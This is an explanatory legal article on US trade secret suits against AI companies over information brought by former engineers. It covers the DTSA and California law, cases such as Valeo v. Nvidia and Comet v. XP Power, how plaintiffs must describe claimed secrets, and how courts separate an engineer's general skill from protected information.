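# Trade secret suits against AI companies over information brought by former employees

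## What trade secret law protects when an engineer changes jobs

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Source code, product designs and methods of preparing training data can all qualify. US law lets the owner sue for misappropriation, which means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent, while knowing or having reason to know of the wrong. Such suits against AI companies often start when an engineer leaves one technology company for another and the old employer claims that the engineer took its secrets. The old employer may sue the engineer, the new employer or both. Most of these suits are in California, and they usually rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) and the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act (CUTSA).

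### Files, memory and skill

Mohammad Moniruzzaman worked from 2015 to August 2021 as an engineer at Valeo, which supplies parking and driving assistance technology to car makers. His last project there was for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo provided the ultrasonic sensors and the AI company Nvidia provided the software. In September 2021 he joined Nvidia and continued working on the same project. Judge Noël Wise described these events in an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025). Neither company disputed that he had downloaded Valeo source code and documents to his personal computer, or that he had access to them while he built software at Nvidia. Valeo employees recognized the company's source code during a video conference, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer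 Who Stole Data* (2025). German police searched Moniruzzaman's home in May 2022, and in September 2023 a German court convicted him of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing Valeo's trade secrets.

Confidential files are the easiest case. They belong to the old employer, and an engineer who leaves may not take them.

Misuse of remembered details is harder to prove, as the same lawsuit shows. In 2023 Nvidia hired a second Valeo engineer, Mohamed Shawki Elamir. He had once emailed himself a Valeo document for a doctoral thesis that Valeo sponsored, but he testified that he never opened or used any Valeo material after he left. According to Nvidia, Valeo's theory for one of the claimed secrets was that Elamir had memorized the technology and rebuilt it at Nvidia. Judge Wise rejected that claim before trial because Valeo had little evidence against Elamir's sworn testimony except its own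 expert's opinion.

Valeo lost that point for lack of proof, and secrets an engineer remembers can still be protected after the ruling. The federal definition covers information "whether tangible or intangible", and Buchalter's *Civil Jury Instructions Under the DTSA* (2024) includes an instruction headed "Trade Secrets May Include Information that Is Learned or Memorized". An engineer who reconstructs a secret procedure from memory can be as liable as one who copied it to a drive. Reconstruction from memory is harder to prove, though, because it leaves no download log and very little other evidence.

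A worker's general skill and knowledge, meaning training, experience and know-how, belong to the worker, who may use them in any job. Elamir made this argument about his Nvidia code, testifying that it contained only "basic" functions that "anyone working on this problem" would have used. Disputes become difficult when a detail remembered from a former job is hard to distinguish from an engineer's ordinary competence.

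### The federal definitions

The DTSA's definitions are in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. This civil statute is in the criminal title because Congress added the owner's right to sue in 2016 to a 1996 law on the theft of trade secrets.

Under section 1839(3), almost any business, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret, including designs, methods, processes, prototypes and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Before 2016, the comparison was with "the public". Congress replaced this with a person "who can obtain economic value" from the information, so the test now depends on what competitors know.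 A training technique familiar to every AI laboratory is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

The requirement that a trade secret have economic value can be hard to meet in a fast-moving field. In *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, a Texas case about autonomous trucks, the claimed secrets include methods for categorizing and labeling the road data used to train the trucks. Brown (2026) points out in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that know-how developed over years at great expense for one generation of machine learning may be worth much less to someone building with the next, even if it has stayed secret.

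Section 1839(6) defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to do so. The definition excludes reverse engineering (taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works), independent derivation, and any other lawful way of getting the information. A trade secret therefore gives its owner no monopoly, and if two AI companies arrive at the same method separately, neither has a claim against the other.

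Section 1839(5) then sets out what a defendant must have done. There are three routes to liability, and a plaintiff needs only one of them:

- Acquisition: the defendant obtained the secret, knowing or having reason to know that someone had acquired it by improper means. The plaintiff need not show that the defendant went on to do anything with it.
- Disclosure: the defendant passed the secret on without the owner's consent.
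- Use: the defendant exploited the secret without the owner's consent, for example in writing its own software.

Disclosure and use matter most for departing engineers, because they have usually learned the old employer's secrets properly, by doing their jobs. But they learned them under a duty of secrecy, and anyone who discloses or uses a secret while knowing of such a duty commits misappropriation. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, cites a 2010 California appeal decision, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, which held that possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation.

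On every route to liability, the plaintiff must also prove each defendant's state of mind separately. The engineer nearly always knows where the information came from, but the new employer may not. The employer is liable for disclosing or using a secret if, at the time, it knew or had reason to know that the secret came through someone who had obtained it improperly or owed the old employer a duty of secrecy. Under the "reason to know" standard, a company cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. Because the test applies at the time of use, a company that began using the secret innocently can become liable if it continues after a warning. Even an accidental recipient, say of a misdirected email, can be liable if it learns of the mistake before materially changing its position in reliance on the information.

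One of the main disputes in the Valeo case was what Nvidia knew. Nvidia maintained that it knew of no use of Valeo's secrets by Moniruzzaman before the police search, and that it removed his contributions from its code afterwards. Valeo replied that the removal was incomplete. Judge Wise found that Valeo had enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to decide both questions.

### Two statutes side by side

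The DTSA leaves state remedies for misappropriation in place (Section 1838), so an owner can sue under both federal and state law in one complaint, as Valeo did. For most purposes the two are alike. The definitions of improper means and misappropriation in the California Code's *Civil Code Section 3426.1* (2023) closely match the federal ones, and Judge Wise applied a single test to both of Valeo's claims: the plaintiff owned a trade secret, the defendant misappropriated it, and the plaintiff suffered damage as a result.

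Unlike a CUTSA claim, a federal claim requires that the secret relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce, under section 1836 (*Civil proceedings*) of the U.S. Code. That is seldom an obstacle for an AI company. The more practical difference is how the statutes treat information that a competitor could easily have found by proper means, such as in trade journals. Such information is not a trade secret under the DTSA, whereas under CUTSA its easy availability is a defense, according to a legislative comment reproduced with California's standard jury instruction, CACI's *Improper Means of Acquiring Trade Secret*. The choice of statute can therefore affect which side has to raise the issue.

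The federal statute also lets a company bring a trade secret suit in federal court against another company from the same state. Lex Machina (2026), a legal analytics company, found claims under the statute in more than 80 percent of new trade secret suits in federal court, although suits there under state law alone had become more frequent in each of the previous two years.

### California's ban on non-competes

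Elsewhere in the country, an employer can often use a contract to stop an engineer from working for a rival. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that most states enforce a promise not to compete if its duration and geographic reach are reasonable. A federal rule of April 2024 would have banned most such clauses nationwide, but the Federal Trade Commission announced in late 2025 that it would no longer seek to enforce the rule, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis.

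California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract to the extent that it restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. An amendment in force since January 1, 2024 requires courts to read the ban broadly and to void non-competes in employment "no matter how narrowly tailored". The ban also covers contracts that the worker never signed, which would seem to include an agreement between two companies not to hire each other's engineers.

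An employer might try to get the same result through trade secret law, by arguing that the engineer cannot do the new job without drawing on the old employer's secrets. Courts in some other states accept this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, but California's do not. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), as Tishler recounts, a California appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. Judge Wise relied on that line of authority when she ruled for Nvidia on one of Valeo's claimed secrets, where Valeo had inferred from Elamir's work at Nvidia that he must have disclosed what he knew. Similarly, under the DTSA a federal court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

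A California employer can hold former staff to their confidentiality promises but cannot stop them from joining a competitor, so trade secret law is the main restraint on what they do in the new job. A departing employee may legally work for a direct competitor but may not take proprietary information along. Hines (2026), in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, calls this distinction "easy to state and difficult to enforce."

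### How a suit proceeds

The former employer starts the suit by filing a complaint, which sets out its allegations. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case because the complaint, even if true, does not state a valid claim. *xAI v. OpenAI* ended at this stage in June 2026, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In the meantime, the plaintiff can ask for interim orders: a temporary restraining order (TRO), which briefly preserves the situation until a hearing, or a preliminary injunction, which binds a party until the court has decided the case. If the complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and testimony. A court can order expedited discovery so that part of this happens earlier. Either side may then seek summary judgment, which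 asks the judge to decide any claim on which the evidence leaves no genuine dispute. The remaining claims go to trial, but few cases get that far. Valeo sued in November 2023, won and lost parts of the summary judgment ruling in August 2025, and settled that December, a month before the trial date. Lex Machina estimates that about 65 percent of federal trade secret cases resolved between 2023 and 2025 ended in a likely settlement. Those that reached trial took a median of 1,124 days, a little over three years.

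### Why AI companies sue

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* said these suits have become popular because companies compete fiercely for AI engineers and AI technology has relatively little other intellectual property protection.

Patents and copyright leave gaps in the protection of AI training methods. To get a patent, an inventor must publish enough detail for others skilled in the field to make and use the invention. If a company patented a training method that runs only inside its own data centers, it would teach rivals the method and then struggle to detect which of them used it. Copyright protects code as written but not the methods it carries out, so an engineer who writes fresh code for the same procedure may not infringe. Trade secret law does cover methods, and it requires no government application. The law firm Steptoe notes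 that trade secrets can arise instantly and that owners can lose them just as quickly.

The scarcity of engineers gives employers another motive to sue, less tied to any particular secret, because a suit against one departing engineer may discourage colleagues from leaving. OpenAI makes a similar allegation against Apple. Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees in July 2026, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have moved to OpenAI and accuses Apple of trying to stop more from leaving, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Apple has dismissed the counterclaims as an attempt to distract from its own case.

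Lex Machina counted more than 1,500 new trade secret cases in federal courts in 2025, the highest total it has recorded. Daily Journal's *Boom times for trade secret cases and antitrust settlements* (2026) reports that new cases in California's federal courts rose 73 percent, from 120 in 2024 to 208 in 2025. These figures cover every industry, so they don't measure how much of the growth is due to AI.

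### The main cases

All of these cases except *CreateAI v. Bot Auto* went to federal court in California.

| Case | Subject of the alleged secrets | Course of the case |
|---|---|---|
| *Waymo v. Uber* | Self-driving cars | Waymo sued in February 2017; the parties settled during trial in February 2018 |
| *WeRide v. Kun Huang* | Self-driving cars | WeRide sued in 2018 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2019 |
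| *Valeo v. Nvidia* | Parking assistance software | Valeo sued in November 2023; the parties settled in December 2025 |
| *xAI v. Li* | The Grok chatbot | xAI sued its former engineer in August 2025 and obtained a TRO |
| *xAI v. OpenAI* | Source code and other xAI information | xAI sued in September 2025; the judge dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026 |
| *Apple v. OpenAI* | Consumer hardware | Apple sued in July 2026; OpenAI filed counterclaims on November 27, 2026; still running |
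| *CreateAI v. Bot Auto* | Autonomous trucks | A Texas appeal court ruled on September 15, 2026 |

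## What an AI company must identify as its secret

A company that sues over a departed engineer must first show that it had information that meets the legal definition of a trade secret, and it must describe that information precisely enough for the defendant to respond. AI developers keep a great deal confidential, but some of it is close to what their rivals already know.

### Generally known and readily ascertainable

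Under the DTSA, information is secret only if it is not generally known and not readily ascertainable by competitors through proper means. The first test is easier to apply because the second depends on what competitors could have done, whether or not they did it. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case about components for chip-making equipment, the trial judge told jurors that information is readily ascertainable if someone could lawfully obtain, develop or reverse engineer it "without significant difficulty, effort, or expense".

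Three senior engineers left Comet for XP with thousands of confidential documents and delivered complete designs for XP's new products in nine days. The jury awarded Comet $40 million. On July 14, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that XP must prove the secrets were readily ascertainable. That is the California rule, but Comet had dropped its California claims during the trial, and the DTSA required Comet to prove that the secrets were not readily ascertainable. One of the three appeal judges dissented because he thought a properly instructed jury would probably have reached the same verdict. In September, Comet applied to the Supreme Court for more time and attached the Ninth Circuit opinion, so the ruling may not be final.

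Wiseman and Weikel (2026) recount in *9th Circ. Ruling Exposes A Flaw In Federal Trade Secrets Law* that California deliberately left the "readily ascertainable" test out of CUTSA's definition after technology industry groups argued that it would "muddy the meaning of a trade secret". They want Congress to remove the test from the DTSA too.

The federal test could become harder to meet as AI systems get better at piecing together public information. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses this concern and a plausible reply, that information an AI system can easily assemble from public sources arguably does not deserve protection.

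### What an AI developer holds

Source code is the clearest case of a trade secret, because customers can use a chatbot without seeing its code. Publishing code ends its secrecy, and AI developers build on open-source software that anyone can download, so a plaintiff that claims its whole code base is probably claiming some public material.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* concludes that the weights of leading models, and the proprietary methods that produced them, "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. A company that releases its weights for download gives up their secrecy, but it can still protect the rest. *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor's (2025) testimony to a congressional subcommittee, points out that a developer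 may call a model "open" and still withhold the data, source code and methods behind it.

Nobody can fully explain what a large model's weights do, but Villasenor argues that a company can own a secret it does not understand. He imagines an employee who instructs an AI system to write out an algorithm that the system developed on its own. The employee leaves with the description unread, then studies it and builds a competing product. No human knew the algorithm when the employee left, but Villasenor thinks it would make no sense to deny the company a claim. The statute's wording supports him, since protection depends on what other people know and the statute does not mention the owner's knowledge.

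A rival without access to a model's weights may still learn from the product through distillation, which means asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Whether this is lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation remains disputed. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy (2025) recalls that several members of a panel at a 2023 conference laughed when she asked whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* now warns that competitors are getting better at reverse engineering. Developers try to prevent it by contract. According to Rutgers Law, where Hrdy teaches, companies like OpenAI make users accept terms that limit reverse engineering.

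Training data is often public in its raw form, and copying a web page does not make it secret. But a developer can keep secret which sources it chose, how it cleaned and labeled them, and the proportions in which it combined them, known as the data mixture. The proportions stop being secret if a paper reports them, and a labeled set is not secret if its supplier is free to sell it to everyone.

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before a training run, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the weights. A training schedule determines how these settings change during the run. Papers and open-source code disclose typical values, so a single setting is rarely a secret. A complete set tuned for a very large model is more likely to qualify, because a rival would have to pay for its own trial runs to find it. The more those runs cost, the harder it is to argue that the values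 are readily ascertainable.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The basic technique is in textbooks, but a developer's own tasks, its scoring rules and the order in which it applies them may be known to nobody else. Steptoe lists reinforcement datasets and protocols among an AI developer's "crown jewels". A developer is most likely to disclose such secrets by publishing its own research. It can no longer sue over a method its scientists have published, although it may still protect details that the paper left out.

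Evaluation results include the scores of unreleased models and the records of experiments. According to Villasenor, knowledge gained from testing about how to improve a system is protectable. Some of that knowledge is negative know-how, meaning knowledge of which approaches fail. A score stops being secret when the company announces it. It may also lose protection when the model goes on sale, if anyone can run the same test.

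The design of a data center is only partly hidden. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* cites a 1970 appeal decision that hiring an aerial photographer to capture the layout of a plant under construction might be an improper means of getting a secret. Online maps have since made many such layouts public. The software that manages the chips' power and the wiring between the chips are better candidates for trade secrets than the building's footprint, provided that contractors and suppliers have promised confidentiality.

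Product roadmaps can also qualify, since the law covers plans for designing an AI product and bringing it to market. They lose their value sooner than anything else on this list, because a launch date is useful to a competitor only until the launch. Competitors also learn nothing from a plan to build a larger model next year, because they would already have assumed it.

### Reasonable measures

The Ninth Circuit's *InteliClear, LLC v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020) shows what can satisfy the reasonable-measures requirement. InteliClear had built a database system that brokerage firms use to process securities trades. The predecessor of ETC, a brokerage services company, licensed it in 2008 and promised to keep what it learned confidential during and after the license. ETC had already begun building its own system when it ended the license in 2018 and certified that it had destroyed all copies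 of InteliClear's. After InteliClear's general manager noticed similarities between the two systems, ETC let a forensic firm compare them, and the firm reported "abundant evidence" of identical elements. InteliClear then sued under the DTSA and CUTSA.

ETC argued that parts of the system could not be secret because users saw them on their screens. The Ninth Circuit held that a jury could still find for InteliClear, which had encrypted its source code and required licensees to agree to confidentiality. An owner may share a secret with employees and licensees without losing trade secret protection, so long as they receive it in confidence.

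An AI developer's measures usually fall under three headings:

- Access controls: only staff who need the weights or the training code can open them, and the system records each download.
- Agreements: employees, contractors and suppliers promise confidentiality in writing.
- Exit procedures: the company cuts off a departing engineer's access, collects company devices, and asks for written confirmation that no files remain on personal devices or accounts.

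These steps also produce evidence. A download log shows which files the engineer took, and a signed reminder makes it hard for the engineer to claim ignorance later.

An owner can lose its whole claim if the secret is disclosed to an AI tool. IPWatchdog describes *Trinidad v. OpenAI* as a case in which protection was lost through voluntary disclosure to an AI platform. According to Hrdy, cited by Bloomberg Government, another court suggested that when someone enters a secret into a public AI tool, the "property right is extinguished". In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy argues that the risk of employees sharing secrets with chatbots raises, "at the margins", the standard owners must meet, though she expects companies to adapt as they did to earlier technologies.

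More ordinary lapses are harder to assess. If every employee can open a folder of training recipes, the defendant will argue that the company did not treat them as secrets, and the company will point to the confidentiality agreement each employee signed. Apple's file permissions are in dispute in its case against OpenAI.

### When the plaintiff must describe the secret

Section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which LexBlog quotes, requires a plaintiff to identify its trade secret "with reasonable particularity" before it begins discovery relating to that secret. The statute does not define how much detail that requires. The timing protects the defendant, because a plaintiff that read its rival's files first might claim whatever it found there as its own secret. The defendant also needs to know what the claimed secret is before it can look for the same information in published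 papers.

The DTSA has no such provision, and two Ninth Circuit rulings have dealt with the gap. In InteliClear's case, ETC moved for summary judgment the day after discovery began, before either side had produced anything. InteliClear had at first described its secrets as the system's "unique design and concepts" together with its software, formulas, processes and logic. It answered ETC's motion with a sealed declaration that named particular tables, columns, account identifiers and methods of filling the tables with data. The trial judge still ruled for ETC, reasoning that the declaration identified only "some" of the secrets, so InteliClear might add others later.

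The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in October 2020. It held that InteliClear needed to identify only one secret with sufficient particularity at that stage, that a jury could find it had done so, and that the trial judge should have allowed some discovery before deciding. But the court also said that a plaintiff cannot rely on catchall phrases, broad categories, or a pile of documents in which the judge is supposed to find the secret. The opinion cites an earlier software case, *IDX v. Epic*, in which a 43-page description failed because it did not separate the secrets from everything else in the program.

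Some lawyers took the ruling to mean that federal law also required plaintiffs to identify their trade secrets before discovery. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020) gave this reading but noted that the judges had not cited specific words in the DTSA as the basis for the rule.

The second ruling rejected that reading. Quintara, a Californian DNA-sequencing company, sued its competitor Ruifeng for taking customer and vendor databases, marketing plans and other material, as Proskauer's *9th Circuit Clarifies DTSA Trade Secret Disclosure Requirements* describes. Although Quintara relied on the DTSA alone, the trial judge ordered it to meet the California standard before discovery. Quintara added detail, Ruifeng objected again, and the judge struck out nine of the eleven claimed secrets. According to Mondaq's *Trade Secret Law Evolution Podcast Episode 79*, Quintara later dropped one of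 the remaining two and lost on the other before a jury.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit reversed an order striking nine trade secrets claimed by the plaintiff in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* It held that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with reasonable particularity at the start of discovery. Whether the plaintiff has described them well enough is a question of fact for summary judgment or trial, and a judge can rarely throw out a claimed secret earlier as a penalty for vagueness. Quintara had made no claim under the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act, so the court did not have to decide whether federal judges hearing such claims must apply section 2019.210 of the California Code of Civil Procedure, which requires this identification before discovery.

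Plaintiffs under the DTSA still cannot stay vague about their secrets for long. The complaint needs enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* notes that a judge may then be able to limit early discovery to whether the plaintiff has identified its secrets. Judges also press for shorter lists before trial. Comet cut its claimed secrets from twenty to five at the trial judge's urging, and Waymo had to narrow its list in its suit against Uber.

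Lawyers disagree about the effects of *Quintara*. Patently-O's *Quintara Clarifies — and Complicates — Trade Secret Identification Under the DTSA* (2025) accepts that federal law does not require plaintiffs to identify their secrets with particularity up front, but criticizes the court for making particularity a jury question. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Pleading Remains ‘Amorphous’ After 9th Cir. Cases*, Armin Ghiam of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth predicted more suits because cases that get further are worth more in settlement.

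*Comet* has since made suing under the DTSA less attractive, because a plaintiff that relies on the Act to delay identifying its secret precisely also takes on the heavier burden of proof. Wiseman and Weikel advise plaintiffs to avoid the DTSA where they can. That advice is good for a company that can describe its secret at the start of the suit, but less useful for one that is still finding out what its former engineer took.

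Vagueness can also undo a win at trial. In *Coda v. Goodyear* (discussed in Faegre Drinker, 2026), a jury awarded $64 million, almost all of it in punitive damages, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. A federal appeals court agreed in 2025, finding that the alleged secrets were not definite enough, not secret, or not used by Goodyear.

### Rewriting "our post-training method"

Baake finds in *The Goldilocks Problem* that AI plaintiffs often fail because they describe their technology at the wrong level of detail, even when parts of it are valuable and secret. The description has to make sense to a layperson and still distinguish the secret from what specialists already know.

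An AI company that claims "our post-training method" as a secret has named only a category. Every major developer does post-training, which turns a model trained on a mass of text into a useful product. Farella Braun + Martel's *Why Distinguishing Trade Secrets From Public Knowledge Matters* gives "our deployment methodology" as an example of a description that generally fails for the same reason.

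A first rewrite might read, "Our reinforcement learning method for programming tasks, which selects tasks by difficulty and scores the model's answers with automated tests." The defendant now knows which part of its own work is at issue, and the judge can limit discovery to that part. But researchers have published both techniques, so if the company stopped here, the defendant could cite a few papers to argue that the method isn't secret.

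The second rewrite sets out the steps and how they fit together: "The method sets aside tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. It returns them to the pool at fixed intervals. It lowers the score of any answer that a second model flags as written only to pass the tests." The company can now argue that the combination is secret even if each step is known. InteliClear made the same argument about its database, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that it was one for a jury to decide. The risk is that this definition ties the company to the full combination, so a rival that uses only two of the three steps can say that it uses something else. A rival could also object that "nearly always" and "fixed intervals" are unclear, as ETC did with InteliClear's word "methodology."

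The third rewrite, filed under seal, gives the values and limits the claim: "The method sets aside tasks that the model solves in more than 85 percent or fewer than 4 percent of attempts, returns them every 600 training steps, and deducts 0.3 from the score of a flagged answer. Named files in our code carry it out. We do not claim difficulty selection, automated tests or second-model review in general. We claim these three steps in this order, with these values."

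The law firm Farella Braun + Martel advises plaintiffs to name specific components and parameter choices, and to explain how a combination differs from industry practice. A description this specific should satisfy a court. In the Ninth Circuit case *Imax v. Cinema Technologies*, the plaintiff lost after long discovery because it had never given the exact dimensions and tolerances it claimed as secret.

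Stating the numbers also carries the greatest risk. A defendant that sets aside tasks above 80 percent will say that it uses a different method, and the company will have to prove that the difference is trivial or that the defendant started from the company's figures. Stating the numbers also discloses the company's method to a competitor's lawyers. A protective order, which restricts who may see the document and what they may do with it, reduces that risk but does not eliminate it.

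### The dispute over claiming too much

According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Camilla Hrdy and John Villasenor both think that AI companies claim too much as secret, and that some categories of information about a leading AI system do not qualify even if the company keeps them confidential. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, Villasenor (2024) opposes a "maximalist approach" to the scope of trade secrets. He would let companies claim algorithms they cannot explain as trade secrets, but a company that sues must learn enough about the algorithm to describe it. It cannot tell the court that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret". In his 2025 testimony, he added that broad claims could hurt competition by discouraging engineers from leaving established AI companies, because such engineers start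 many of the new ones.

Plaintiffs answer that they often have to describe their secrets before they know what was taken. In its suit against OpenAI, for example, xAI alleged, on information and belief, that its engineer Xuechen Li had revealed confidential information in an interview presentation to OpenAI. xAI had not seen any such presentation. OpenAI's *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) denied that the presentation took place and objected that xAI had not specified which trade secrets it contained.

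Plaintiffs also have a commercial reason to be reluctant to identify their secrets precisely. The InteliClear opinion, quoting *IDX*, acknowledges that a precise claim can "tip off a business rival to where the real secrets lie". The trial judge in InteliClear's case answered part of this concern well when he wrote that no amount of discovery from ETC would reveal which elements of its own system InteliClear considered secret.

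A company can describe its own methods without seeing anyone else's files, but it may not know which of them a former engineer took, and so which to put in the complaint. Download logs largely solve that problem when the engineer copied files, but they don't help when the engineer allegedly took a method away in memory. In those cases, a plaintiff has the most reason to begin with a long list of claimed secrets and shorten it as discovery proceeds. Much of the burden of that approach falls on the engineer, because until the list is short and specific, neither the engineer nor the new employer can tell which techniques are safe to use.

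## How courts separate an engineer's general skill from protected information

A plaintiff that describes its secret precisely can still lose if the court decides the information is part of the engineer's general skill and knowledge. Neither the DTSA nor CUTSA spells out this rule. Judges developed it in disputes over departing employees long before either statute existed, and courts in all fifty states accept it, according to *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy, 2019).

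An influential statement of the rule appears in section 42 of the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a 1995 summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, scholars and lawyers. Under comment d to that section, a former employer cannot claim an employee's general skill, knowledge, training and experience as a trade secret, even if the employer paid for the employee to acquire them. For example, if an AI company spends heavily on teaching a junior engineer to run large training jobs, the engineer may still use that general skill at a competitor.

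The reasons for the rule and for limiting it come from older cases. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), Justice Cohen wrote for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that restraints on former employees weaken their bargaining position and slow the spread of ideas and methods. He found it paradoxical that the more expert people become, the harder such restraints make it for them to advance in their own industry. But he accepted that a business could not afford to pay for research if employees were free to take the results to a rival, and that a growing company has to trust its staff with secrets.

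In *Winston Research Corporation v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company* (1965), Judge Browning of the Ninth Circuit wrote that trade secret restrictions burden employees more as they become more accomplished and specialized. He gave no weight to the argument that secrecy encourages research, because he thought a recent Supreme Court decision on patents ruled it out. The Supreme Court later accepted that argument in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), so courts now consider the owner's investment as well as the employee's breach of confidence.

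### Where three courts drew the line

Greenberg was the chief chemist of the Buckingham Wax Company, which made cleaning products. He spent about half his time analyzing competitors' products, copying them and modifying the formulas. In August 1957 he left for Brite, a customer that had bought about $35,000 of Buckingham's products a year, and received a quarter of its stock. Brite then began making its own floor cleaner, floor finishes and disinfectant, and sold them in the same cans with the same labels as before. The trial judge found that Greenberg had taken Buckingham's formulas with him and permanently barred Brite from using them.

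The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed that decision. Cohen assumed that the formulas were trade secrets and asked whether Greenberg had a duty to keep them secret. When an employer shows an employee an existing secret, the employee implicitly promises to keep it. But Greenberg had developed these formulas himself, in routine work, with little help or supervision and no written contract. The court held that they were part of his own technical knowledge and that he could use them anywhere. Brite could use them too, because Greenberg's right to use them would mean little if nobody could hire him to do so.

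Few AI engineers could win on that argument today, because most sign agreements that cover what they develop at work. Such agreements mattered in *Winston*. Mincom, a division of 3M, had spent four years developing a tape recorder that kept the tape moving at an unusually steady speed. Earlier machines used a heavy flywheel to smooth the motion, but it prevented the motor from correcting errors quickly. Mincom removed the flywheel, made the other rotating parts lighter and added a control system that could respond to a wide range of speed changes. In May 1962 the head of the program left and founded Winston with Mincom's former sales manager. They hired many of Mincom's technicians and built an equally accurate machine in about fourteen months.

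Winston admitted following the same general approach. Browning held that it was free to do so, because an expert had testified that any technician in the field who wanted such accuracy would choose light parts and a responsive control system. But Mincom had found the exact specifications by long trial and error, and they remained its secret even though the basic parts were publicly known. Winston's employees had worked out the specifications themselves, but this did not help Winston because they had promised in writing to keep such information confidential. The court upheld a two-year ban on using the specifications, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to catch up.

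The third case came from the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. SI Handling sold a system that moved materials around factories on small cars, which a spinning tube drove along rails. General Motors was its most important customer. Several of SI's executives and engineers left to build a similar system for another company, and the trial judge barred three of the engineers from designing any car-on-track system.

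Judge Higginbotham (1985), in *SI Handling Systems, Inc. v. Michael E. Heisley*, considered each claimed secret separately. Eight qualified, including the tolerances of the tube's fittings, a test of the tube's roundness, a safety margin used in friction calculations, a book of design formulas and the company's cost data. The names of cheaper suppliers did not qualify, because the suppliers were free to tell anyone. Knowledge of who made the decisions at General Motors and what they wanted to buy did not qualify either.

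SI also claimed its engineers' "know-how", which the court divided into the ability to solve new problems and the experience to avoid old mistakes. Higginbotham held that SI owned the formulas and test methods its engineers had produced, but not the ability they had used to produce them. He sent the case back for a narrower injunction.

### What courts weigh

Under the Restatement, information about one employer's products or methods is more likely to be a trade secret than information about how the industry generally works. The worker's claim is stronger the more widely others in the trade know the information. Defendants therefore often argue that any competent engineer would have done the same thing. That argument succeeded in *Winston* for the general approach, but it failed in *SI Handling* for the tube test. Higginbotham asked why SI's own competent engineers had begun using the test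 only after years of making the product.

Courts also look at what the worker already knew when hired. *Futurecraft Corp. v. Clary*, a 1962 California appeals decision, concerned a valve engineer named Koutnik. The trial judge found that much, and probably most, of his knowledge came from an earlier job at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Futurecraft lost. An AI engineer who published papers on filtering training data before joining a company is in a similar position, at least for the methods in those papers.

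Courts also consider who developed the information. The tension between an employer's secrets and an employee's own abilities is an old one in Massachusetts (Bombard and Santeusanio, *Boston Bar Journal*, 2018). In *Chomerics, Inc. v. Ehrreich*, a 1981 Massachusetts case, the researcher had run his field as an "almost private domain" at the company and remembered every phase of the work in detail. The court did not regard his knowledge as information acquired from someone else, so it asked whether he had behaved improperly in using it. A signed agreement can outweigh this factor, as in *Winston*.

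Taking documents counts heavily against a worker. Someone who copies a file can hardly argue that its contents were already part of their ordinary skill, and the file shows exactly what information left the company. But copying does not make public information secret. A downloaded folder may hold textbook methods as well as valuable ones, and the plaintiff still has to separate them.

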